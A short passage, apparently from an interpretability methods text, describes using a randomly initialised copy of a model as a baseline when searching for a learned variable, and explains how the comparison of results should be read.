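A direct check is to run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model, with the same kind of map, amount of training data and held-out groups. If the search does equally well on both models, its accuracy is not evidence of a mechanism learned in training. If it does much better on the trained model, training must have made the variable easier to find or manipulate, but the model may still not use it on ordinary prompts.
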